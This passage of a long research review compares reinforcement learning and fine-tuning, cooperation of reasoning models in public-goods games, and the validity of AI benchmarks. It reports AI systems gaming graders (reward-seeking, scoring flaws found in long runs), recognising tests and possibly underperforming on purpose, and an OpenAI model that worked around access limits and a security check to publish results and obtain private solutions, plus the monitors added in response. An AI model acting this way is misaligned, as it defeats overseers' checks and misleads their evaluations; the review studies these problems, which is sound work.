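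| Navigation, images | New cities | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

Fine-tuning made the model worse after every change, and reinforcement learning made it better. On text navigation, reinforcement learning raised per-step accuracy from 80.8% to 91.8%, and this gain compounds over a route. If errors are independent, the success rate on a ten-step route rises from 12% to about 43%. The result for new cities is less certain than its size suggests, because the three percentages match 3, 2 and 14 successes out of 18, so the test may have had only 18 trials.

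The model trained with reinforcement learning still solved only 15% of hands under the new card values. The method's advantage depended on feedback from a program that checked each answer and let the model revise it. Training improved performance on the new rule by 6 points with up to ten checks per hand, but by only 0.5 points with one check.

Reinforcement learning also needed some fine-tuning first. Without it, the model wrote long, rambling answers that the program couldn't score, and every run failed. After too much fine-tuning, reinforcement learning couldn't undo the model's overfitting to the old rule. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) tries to close the gap by filtering the fine-tuning data. It also notes that small models trained to imitate a stronger model's outputs can match or beat reinforcement learning at reasoning, so the weakness Chu and colleagues found may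 come partly from the examples used for fine-tuning.

### Success in one attempt and in many

A model that does better after reinforcement learning may have gained an ability or may just use an old one more often. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to tell these apart with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. To estimate it, researchers generate n attempts at each problem, count the c correct ones, and average

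1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

over all problems, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n are all wrong. If 2 of 10 attempts are correct, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%.

Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems with a reward for correct answers. The table shows the trained model's results on new problems of the same kind.

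| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@100. Suppose a model solves each of two problems in 5% of attempts. After training, it always solves one and never solves the other. Its pass@1 rises from 5% to 50%, but its pass@100 falls from 99% to 50%.

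On AIME 2024, the untrained model solved 23 of 30 problems at least once, and a trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. Some correct answers could be lucky guesses, because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999 and the researchers drew up to 1,024 attempts. So they read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. After removing problems that were easy to guess, they found that the untrained model had produced a valid solution to at least five of the seven hard problems it had answered. The same pattern appeared in programming, where guesses rarely pass the tests.

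The evidence that reinforcement learning makes few new problems solvable is stronger than the evidence that it makes some solvable problems unsolvable. Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms by pass@256. On the harder test, three scored slightly above the untrained model's 69.1%. On the easier MATH500 test, all six scored above the untrained model's 96.2%, ranging from 96.4% to 97.4%. The only clear decline in the table came with longer training.

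A Qwen model trained to imitate the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, did better than its base model however many attempts each was allowed. Yue and colleagues conclude that a model can gain new ways of reasoning by imitating a teacher, while reinforcement learning mostly makes existing ones more frequent.

This conclusion is compatible with the card game results. Reinforcement learning can make a model that already does some arithmetic more reliable at it, which helps when a queen is worth 12. Fine-tuning on solutions in which queens are always worth 10 pushes the model toward those particular equations, so it can generalise less well than strengthening an existing ability.

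### When reliability amounts to a new ability

For long tasks, the distinction between creating an ability and bringing out an existing one becomes less useful. Suppose a model gets each step right half the time and a task needs 50 steps. It would succeed about once in 10¹⁵ attempts, so no practical number of attempts would reveal the ability. If training raises its accuracy per step to 99%, it succeeds 61% of the time. Training has then made the task feasible by making the model more reliable at steps it could already do.

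Succeeding at least once in 256 attempts is also of little use without a way to recognise the successful attempt. A program can check which pieces of code work, but a negotiator can't make 256 opening offers to the same seller and keep the best.

Others dispute the finding itself. Motwani and colleagues' chain-trained model beat its base model on longer chains even with 128 tries each. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its base if training follows a curriculum. Yue and colleagues themselves suggest that larger training runs, better exploration and many rounds of interaction with an environment could produce new reasoning. Their models had at most 32 billion parameters, so their results don't establish a limit for the leading models of late 2026.

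They also explain why game-playing systems seem to differ from language models. A program that learns Go from scratch can drift toward any strategy that wins, but a language model starts with strong tendencies from pretraining, and attempts that stray far from these are usually nonsense and earn no reward. DORA fits this account, since it learned Diplomacy entirely through self-play.

### Reasoning models in public-goods games

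Reinforcement learning has been central to building reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In 2025, two groups reported that these models cooperated less than ordinary chat models.

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) used a public-goods game with four players. Each player either keeps an endowment or contributes it to a pool, which is doubled and divided equally among all four. If everyone contributes, everyone doubles their money. But a player always earns more in a single round by not contributing. For example, someone who keeps their endowment while the other three contribute ends up with 2.5 times the endowment. The table shows how often models contributed in 100 separate games.

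| Developer | Chat model | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 96 | o1: 20 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 100 | Flash Thinking: 2 |
| DeepSeek | V3: 23 | R1: 0 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 99 | With extended thinking: 93 |

Telling GPT-4o to work through 15 steps of reasoning reduced its cooperation from 96% to 33%, without any further training. However, GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and one set ended with an instruction to "ensure self-interest", which may have led it to keep the money.

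Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds. In each round, an agent chose between two groups and contributed between 0 and 20 tokens to its group's pool. An agent that contributes c tokens in a group of N earns

(20 − c) + 1.6 × (total contributions) / N

Members of one group got 20 extra tokens to reward or punish each other. They could spend one token to give another agent one token or take away three.

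Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, close to the 18.3 that people contributed in an earlier experiment. The other chat models contributed between 13.7 and 14.9. OpenAI's o1-mini contributed 5.4, and 69% of its contributions were 5 tokens or fewer. But o3-mini's contributions rose with its reasoning setting, from 9.3 at low to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. The rise may be chance, since the high setting had only one run, but it doesn't fit the idea that more reasoning means less cooperation.

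### Lost ability or changed tendency?

A low contribution in a single round is weak evidence of poor social ability, because a player who understands the rules and wants the most money would contribute little. GPT-4o's 96% doesn't show that it understood the dilemma better.

Later results also suggest that models differ mainly in their tendency to cooperate. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games. The models scored similarly on coordination and strategic reasoning, but their cooperation rates in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. In this game, each of two players does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A model's developer explained more of the variation than its reasoning capability did. Gemini 2.5 Flash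 cooperated 28.5% of the time and its thinking version 26.5%, a much smaller gap than Li and Shirado found between the Gemini 2.0 models.

Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through the first nine rounds of a ten-round game but never in the last, when nobody could retaliate, so its final defection was evidently strategic rather than an inability to cooperate. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), three newer reasoning models always cooperated in a harmony game, where cooperating is also best for the individual, while the non-reasoning models did not always cooperate.

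Repeated games give some evidence of a lost ability. When Li and Shirado had groups play ten rounds, four copies of GPT-4o earned 3,932 points on average and four copies of o1 earned 740. Even a selfish player should want the larger sum. But the researchers told the models only that future interactions were uncertain, so o1 may have treated each round as the last. A more direct test would be to instruct each model to maximise the group's earnings and check whether the gap closes.

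It is also doubtful that reinforcement learning explains why longer histories reduce cooperation. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared seven small open models at three stages: after pretraining, after supervised fine-tuning, and after further training on preferences or rewards. Copies of each version played 200 rounds of several games, seeing either the last 2 rounds or the last 40. The longer history reduced cooperation by 1.2 percentage points after pretraining, 8.1 after fine-tuning and 10.9 after the last stage. Most of the effect was therefore present before any preference or reward training, and the increase from 8.1 to 10.9 points could be due to chance.

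In single public-goods decisions, models from the last stage even contributed 8.6 points more often than the fine-tuned ones. This advantage disappeared in repeated play, possibly because one defection stays visible for 40 rounds and leads to others, much as visible mistakes led to more mistakes in the running sums.

### What reinforcement learning spreads

A model can also learn about its grader while it learns the task. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. They instilled the belief by fine-tuning the model on invented articles and textbooks that presented it as fact. Stating the belief in a prompt wouldn't be reliable, since the model might suspect a test.

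They trained two copies with opposite beliefs. One copy learned that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing a loop in Python, while OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops. The other learned the reverse. The grader gap is

(rate of list comprehensions in the first copy) − (rate in the second)

If the first copy uses them 70% of the time and the second 40%, the gap is 30 points in the grader's favour. A model that sided with the leadership would have a negative gap.

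Højmark and colleagues applied this to several stages of one reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. Later stages sided more with the grader, against both users and developers. The gap stayed small when the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, which makes it less likely that later stages were just better at absorbing the documents.

The effect also appeared in a test of honesty, in which the model had to promise not to use a tool that it needed to finish a task. Late in training, whether the model kept the promise depended heavily on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task. Early in training, this belief mattered much less. To check their method, the researchers measured a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to reward-hack. Its grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for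 the original.

These results come from a single run, so they can't show which features of the training caused the change. *Physics of RL* hypothesizes, based on a toy mathematical model, that more varied reinforcement learning is more likely to produce reward-seeking, which means choosing actions by thinking about what will be rewarded.

A simplified example shows why training in varied environments could matter. Suppose each environment has its own trick with a weight of 0.1, and a general strategy that works in all of them has a weight of 0.001. Each round of training doubles the weight of whatever works in that environment. After ten rounds in one environment, the trick's weight is still 100 times that of the general strategy. After one round in each of ten environments, each trick has doubled to 0.2, while the general strategy has doubled ten times, to just over 1.

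In the toy model from *Physics of RL*, a system that is less likely to think about reward at the start needs more varied training for reward-seeking to win. On logarithmic scales, the boundary between where reward-seeking wins and where it loses is nearly a straight line. But a strategy can work everywhere without being reward-seeking. Reading the rules carefully also works in many environments, and varied training helped agents in Overcooked cooperate with new partners. Højmark and colleagues didn't compare varied training with narrow training, so their experiment doesn't test the hypothesis.

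### The cases side by side

The table covers training that researchers described and, in the last two rows, models whose training is mostly undisclosed.

| Case | Training | What improved | What failed to carry over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linked maths problems | Reinforcement learning, short to long | Chains of five: 3.6% to 9.8% | Geometry got slightly worse |
| Table operations | Imitation of four-step examples | 20 of 20 new four-step tasks | 0 of 20 sixteen-step tasks |
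| Diplomacy, DORA | Self-play from scratch | 87% against top players in the two-player game | 13% against people in the seven-player game |
| Diplomacy, Diplodocus | Self-play held close to human play | 27% against people, first place | No failure in games without talking |
| Belief questions | Reinforcement learning | Hi-ToM: 44% to 81% | OpenToM: no change |
| SOTOPIA | Imitation of GPT-4 | Judge's goal score: 5.1 to 7.3 | Human raters gave lower scores |
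| SOTOPIA | Reinforcement learning on utterances | Judge's score: 1.0 above an imitation-based method | About half the gain with human raters |
| Among Us | Reinforcement learning plus a listening signal | Finding the impostor: 20% to 62% | Not tested with people |
| Persuasion | Imitation of successful conversations | 0.3 points, possibly chance | Little gain to carry over |
| Persuasion | Reward model choosing replies | 2.3 points for Llama models | 0.6 points for companies' models |
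| METR's tasks | Undisclosed | Horizon from one hour to twelve in a year | Weaker on tasks that need judgment |
| Simulated businesses | Undisclosed | Higher balances, fewer breakdowns | All 15 real businesses lost money |

With both reinforcement learning and self-play, transfer depended on whether training offered an easier way to score than learning the ability researchers wanted, so the method alone doesn't predict which gains carried over. Reinforcement learning transferred to new card values but not to new belief stories, where a shortcut had earned nearly the full reward. Agents trained by self-play failed with unfamiliar partners when they could settle on private conventions, but succeeded when a penalty kept them close to human play.

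Imitation has a similar weakness, but it also gave the other methods a starting point, with persuasion as the main exception. It taught Chu and colleagues' model to answer in a format that a program could score, and it produced most of the first gains in SOTOPIA.

### Easy paths and hard paths

Ngo's hard paths hypothesis holds that most environments lead training to narrow skills. DORA's conventions, the belief-story shortcut and the crewmates who won by voting out whoever spoke all fit this hypothesis. In *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development*, Ngo also named multi-agent training as a possible route to general intelligence. These cases count against a simple version of that suggestion, because the systems still found narrow ways to win even though other agents made the environments richer.

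Other results give some support to the idea that training could easily produce general intelligence. Training on linked school problems doubled accuracy on a set of logic puzzles, and practice with one set of card values helped with another. These are small steps, though, and the models already had broad abilities from pretraining. If Yue and colleagues are right that such training mostly changes which of its existing abilities a model uses, these results are weak evidence of how easily an environment could produce general intelligence in the first place.

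Reward-seeking makes it harder to choose between the hypotheses. Ngo pointed out that training scores a model on particular tasks and has no principled way to reward generalising to unseen ones. Training in varied environments is an obvious remedy, because a trick that works in only one of them earns little reward. But a habit of working out what the grader rewards also generalises, and it can make a model look more generally able than it is wherever a grader is present.

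### What the comparisons can't separate

The comparisons often changed the training data along with the method. A model that imitates DeepSeek-R1 learns from a much stronger system, while a model trained with reinforcement learning learns only from its own attempts. The advantage Yue and colleagues found for imitation therefore comes partly from having a good teacher, whose own reasoning came largely from reinforcement learning.

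Many of the open experiments also used the same family of base models, Qwen2.5, including those on linked problems, both 2025 studies of belief training, SOTOPIA-RL and the main pass@k experiments. Chu and colleagues' Llama model needed fine-tuning before it could begin reinforcement learning, whereas DeepSeek had reported success without that step, so whether a method works can depend on the starting model.

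Outsiders can't compare training methods for the strongest models. OpenAI hasn't published how it trained o1 or how that differed from GPT-4o's training, so the gap between 20% and 96% in the public-goods game could come from the reward, the data or the instruction to reason. Comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking avoids much of this problem, because both versions are the same model. The gap there was only six points.

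*RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) removes several of these confounds. It takes copies of a model from different points in pretraining and trains them with reinforcement learning, supervised fine-tuning, or both in sequence, on the same set of questions. Each run continues until the model stops improving, so the amount of computing can still differ between runs. The questions are also mathematics problems, and nobody has run the same comparison on running a business for a year or negotiating.

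## Whether the test environments measure what they claim

A test score supports a claim about an ability only if the test has construct validity, meaning that it measures that ability. The belief stories in Hi-ToM arguably lack construct validity, because a simple rule answers nearly all the questions. The comparison of training methods uses the test scores without checking whether the tests are valid.

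A test can also measure the right ability but lack ecological validity, meaning its results don't carry over to real conditions. The running-sum task measures what its designers wanted but resembles few real jobs. Vending-Bench is much more like a job, but it leaves out the requests for favours that exposed some of the agent's worst judgment in a real shop.

### Vague definitions and convenient samples

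For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences up to 2024. About 78% of the papers defined what they set out to measure, but the reviewers considered 47.8% of those definitions contested. For example, a buyer who pays a little too much and stays friends with the seller can do well on SOTOPIA and badly on SocialReasoning-Bench, because their designers disagree about what good negotiating is.

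The items in a benchmark are a sample of all the tasks that require an ability. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and more than a quarter relied at least partly on items that were easy to get. Mathematics contests are a common source. AIME, which supplied problems for the *R-HORIZON* chains, bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A good score on AIME therefore doesn't predict how well a model will handle larger numbers.

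Only 16% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and about a third compared models with a human baseline. When two reviewers read the same paper, they agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so the exact percentages depend partly on who reviewed the papers.

Comparing benchmarks with each other is a less subjective way to check what they measure. Two tests of the same ability should rank models similarly, and more similarly than tests of different abilities do. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that tests of reasoning agreed with tests of knowledge about as well as with other tests of reasoning. In predicting whether two benchmarks agreed, a shared score format, such as multiple choice, had twice the weight of a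 shared concept (0.275 against 0.138). When the researchers classified formats only by whether a benchmark used a judge model, the weight of format rose to 0.526 and a shared concept no longer predicted agreement.

Scores from judge models may therefore reflect the judges' own biases, whatever the test is meant to measure. This fits with SOTOPIA's judge overrating trained models. However, the study used only single-exchange benchmarks, so it provides no direct evidence about long tasks. Some of the agreement between scores for different abilities may also be genuine, since stronger models tend to do better at everything, and Desai and colleagues did not separate out this general strength.

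### Scoring an agent that does nothing

τ-bench tests agents as customer-service workers for an airline and an online shop. A language model plays the customer, and a program compares the final state of the company's database with the correct one. Some airline customers ask for things that the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The right response is to refuse, which leaves the database as it was, but doing nothing has the same effect. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that an agent that returned only empty replies passed 38% of the airline tasks. An agent based on GPT-4o passed 35%.

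The tasks with forbidden requests change what every score on the test means. If an agent passes 60 of 100 airline tasks, including all 38 with forbidden requests, it has completed only 22 of the other 62, or 35%.

Zhu and colleagues drew on such cases for their Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which examines two links between an ability and a score. A benchmark has task validity if an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability being tested. It has outcome validity if a passing score means that the agent completed the task. Of ten popular benchmarks, seven failed on task validity and seven on outcome validity. All ten had weaknesses in how they reported results.

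The errors could make scores too high or too low. KernelBench, a test of writing code for graphics processors, overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points because it checked them on too few kinds of input. A flaw in SWE-Lancer, a test of freelance programming, would have let an agent score 100% without completing any tasks. OSWorld, which tests computer use, understated one agent's success on browser tasks by 28 points because 13 of the 46 tasks had stopped working when websites changed.

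Running a do-nothing agent takes almost no effort and would have exposed the airline problem immediately. CEO-Bench showed that a simple program with fixed rules is a similarly useful comparison in a simulated business.

### Simulated customers and real ones

Language models play the customers in τ-bench, the suppliers in Vending-Bench and most of the partners in SOTOPIA. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who played the customer on 165 τ-bench tasks. The agent, GPT-5.2 in every case, completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with a simulator. The agent's success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models than with people.

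Simulated customers made the agent's work easier than real people did. They gave all the details at once, stayed polite and rarely complained when the agent made a mistake. Short messages made up 29% of what people wrote but 1% of what GPT-4o wrote when it played the customer. An agent with such customers seldom has to ask for a missing order number or deal with an impatient customer.

Better prompting may not solve this. Zhou and colleagues scored how closely each simulator resembled people, from 0 to 100. Groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other, and the best simulator scored 76.0. When they used their findings to write a more human-like role for GPT-5 mini, some of its habits moved closer to people's, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

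Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that simulated customers both understated and overstated how often an older agent, GPT-4o, succeeded with people. They chose 18 retail tasks, three for each number of successes, from zero to five, that the agent had achieved in five attempts with a simulated customer. The average success rate with simulated customers was therefore 50% by design. With people in the United States it was fairly close, at 45.2%, but the averages hid larger errors. The agent succeeded with people 30.8% of the time on tasks it had always failed in simulation, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks it had completed in three of five simulated attempts.

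Part of this difference is probably chance. An agent that completes a task 20% of the time has about a one in three chance of failing it five times in a row, so some tasks in the hardest group were not as hard as they looked. New attempts at those tasks would succeed more often even with the same simulated customer.

The choice of simulator is a source of error separate from the choice of tasks. Across all 115 retail tasks, the same agent scored 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. Using a single simulator also hides differences between groups of people. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English.

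In the study by Zhou and colleagues, human participants considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the scoring program had marked as failures. The program may still have been right, because a customer can't see the database and may believe in a refund that never happened. But the disagreement shows that a correct database and a satisfied customer are separate outcomes, and a test of social ability arguably needs to measure both.

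Simulated customers can also distort training. An agent that learns from them may come to depend on their habits, as DORA depended on the conventions of its own copies.

### Models that recognise a test

Models are fairly good at telling tests from real use when asked. For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They asked 12 models up to five questions about each record, such as whether it came from a benchmark or a live product. A record's score is the share of answers that point to a test. The researchers then calculated the probability that a random test record scores higher than a random record of real use, counting ties as half. This probability is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect recognition.

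The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors, and Claude Opus 4.6 did best overall. Li and colleagues also cite scores of up to 0.83 from a 2025 study, but that study used different records and questions, so comparing the two doesn't show how fast models are improving. The strongest models of late 2026 are newer than any in the test and may well be better at it.

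Testing with a fixed set of questions can lower a model's measured ability by up to 0.08, more than half the gap between the best and worst models. The model that wrote the replies accounted for about 11% of the variation in the scores of real records. Models may also answer dishonestly, but nobody has tested whether they do.

These figures measure whether models can recognise a test, but a model that can may not think about it unless asked. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, therefore also counts how often models mention being in a test without prompting. It notes that some recognition may be unavoidable, because many of the dangers that testers care about arise only in high-stakes work that nobody yet gives to models. Being given such work is a good reason for a model to suspect a test, however realistic the software.

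Training can make models more likely to say they suspect a test. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced this suspicion rose from 20% to 80% during training. Anthropic reports that the internal representations of the later Claude Sonnet 5 largely distinguish tests from real use, with only modest effects on its behaviour so far. In 2025, the company withheld Claude Haiku 4.5's results on scenarios about blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for a crime. Willison (2025) quotes its explanation that the model had clearly recognised the scenarios as tests, so Anthropic didn't trust the results to represent real situations.

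A model's recognition that it is being tested is a greater problem for measuring what it tends to do than what it can do. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave worse elsewhere, but if it solves a hard problem during a test, it evidently has the ability to. Capability scores can still mislead, because a model can underperform on purpose or use what it remembers about a benchmark, as Claude Fable 5.2 apparently did on Vending-Bench 2.

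Replaying real conversations avoids many of the cues that reveal a test. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user message, and had a new model write the next reply. The new models flagged a possible test about as rarely as they did in real use. When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after release, the replays predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. The replays were less useful for predicting exact rates. The worst prediction was 21 times too low, and on average the predictions were no better than assuming that nothing would change.

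*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) argues that tests can still be informative when models recognise them, if evaluators narrow their claims. For example, a clean record on recognisable tests shows that a model can follow the rules when it suspects someone is checking, which is less than most readers of a safety report would assume.

### Why long runs make testing harder

A set of long tasks is usually small, so chance has a large effect on the score. If an agent succeeds half the time on n independent tasks, the standard error of its success rate is

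√(0.25 / n)

For a success rate of 50% on independent tasks, the standard error is 3.5 percentage points with 200 tasks and 11 with 20. Before later corrections, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take human experts about 14.5 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes METR's Joel Becker as saying that one task more or less could have changed this estimate to something like 8 or 20 hours.

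Human baselines also get expensive as tasks get longer. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000, and three attempts at each of 20 such tasks would cost at least $480,000. Lee also doubts that many experienced programmers would take part, since some would have to leave their jobs to find the time.

An agent that works longer has more chances to find a flaw in the scoring. If it had a 1% chance of finding one each hour, the chance would be 33% over 40 hours and 80% over 160. Some agents actively try to learn how they are scored. METR's August 2026 investigation of a security evaluation found that this seemed to be the agents' main motive for breaking the evaluation's limits.

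Replays work less well for long tasks. Williams and colleagues replaced only the next reply in each conversation. An agent that works for days changes files and sends messages, so a realistic replay has to simulate everything its tools would have returned.

### Failures that OpenAI's tests missed

OpenAI met several of these problems with a general-purpose model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the model did things during limited internal use that existing tests had not revealed.

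In one case, the model had instructions to post the results of an experiment only to Slack, the company's messaging system. The experiment used a public benchmark whose instructions were to submit results on GitHub. The model followed the benchmark's instructions. It spent an hour finding a way past the limits on outside access, then published the results. Earlier models had given up at the same limits. In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem and worked around a security check that blocked it. OpenAI notes that individual steps in such a sequence can look acceptable even when nobody would approve the outcome.

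OpenAI paused access to the model and wrote new tests based on the incidents. It found that its models remembered instructions less well during long runs, and trained this model to remember them better. It also added a monitor that reviews the model's whole session, instead of one action at a time, and can pause the work and alert the user. When the company recreated situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

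Tests based on incidents from real use have better ecological validity than invented ones, but they cover only the kinds of failure that someone has already noticed. Good results on these tests are therefore weak evidence about new kinds of failure. OpenAI similarly concludes that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. It also gives no failure rates from which outsiders could judge the improvement.

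OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a much larger check. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour about half as often as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The card also says that an absence of failures in tests doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings, and it lists evaluation awareness as a limitation.

### Real paid projects

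The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, consists of projects that clients paid freelancers to do. The score is the share of projects on which an agent's work is at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

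A rise this large on real projects is strong evidence that progress isn't limited to artificial tasks. It is also evidence against the view that agents have little practical use because companies' internal work records show short horizons. But Fable 5.2 fell short of the professional on most projects. Freelance projects also usually start with a client who knows what they want. Fable 5.2 had no such client when it ran its own businesses, all of which lost money.

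### Rankings and distances

Even a valid test may not show how fast AI is improving. That requires a scale on which equal steps represent equal amounts of ability, just as a centimetre is the same length anywhere on a ruler. Test scores don't guarantee this. A student who gets 80% in a mathematics exam probably knows more than one who gets 40%, but it would be odd to call the first student twice as good at mathematics. Critics argue that AI benchmarks have the same limitation, so they can rank models but can't measure how much more able one is than another.

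Combining many benchmarks into one index doesn't remove the problem. Such indices typically use a formula like

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

On a question of difficulty 0, a model with an ability of 0 has a 50% chance of answering correctly, a model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance, and a model with an ability of 2 has an 88% chance. The formula therefore treats a rise from 50% to 73% as the same improvement as a rise from 73% to 88%. The distances between abilities depend on the shape of the curve, which the researchers chose. A different curve might fit the answers about as well and rank the models in the same order but space them differently.

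METR's time horizon is measured in hours of human work, which are a real unit but not a unit of AI ability. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6 had one of about twelve. If ability were proportional to the horizon, the step between the two models would be larger than all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale, the same step is only a little more than one doubling. The results can therefore suggest explosive or steady progress, depending on the scale. Fithian's analysis of short tasks showed that even the logarithmic scale has uneven steps.

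The best reply is that many practical questions don't require a scale of ability. Someone who wants to know when an agent will be able to do a week's programming is asking about tasks, and a horizon in hours is in the right unit if METR's tasks resemble theirs. Likewise, someone with 100 projects like those in the Remote Labor Index could expect professional-quality work on about 41 of them, up from two or three a year earlier, although that rise doesn't mean AI is 16 times as able.

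This reply supports forecasts of which tasks agents will be able to do, but not claims that AI has become twice as capable or that its underlying ability is accelerating. The choice of tasks alone can change the apparent speed of progress, as it did when METR revised its task suite.

### The eight cases compared

The table lists the main weakness of each kind of test under each threat.

| Case | Tasks as a sample of the ability | Scoring | Partners | If the model recognises a test |
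|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizons | Mostly software, with few very long tasks | Reward hacking, which reviewers try to catch | None | It may look for flaws in the scoring |
| Chains of dependent steps | One narrow skill at a time | Exact answers, so few errors | None | Probably little effect |
| Simulated businesses | Little contact with ordinary customers | A balance can hide fraud losses and reward lying | Mostly programs and language models | It may play from memory of the benchmark |
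| Diplomacy | One board game with fixed rules | Clear results, but luck matters | People in the main tournaments | Not a concern for agents built only for the game |
| Belief questions | Stating beliefs more often than using them | Shortcuts can earn nearly full marks | None | Familiar stories suggest the expected answer |
| SOTOPIA and similar role-play | Invented characters and goals | Judge models overrate trained models | Mostly language models | It may be more agreeable than usual |
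| Social deduction games | Deception that the rules require | Clear results, but teammates affect them | Almost always language models | The results show ability, not tendency |
| Persuasion trials | Political conversations with paid volunteers | False claims carry little penalty | People | Little effect on whether people change their minds |
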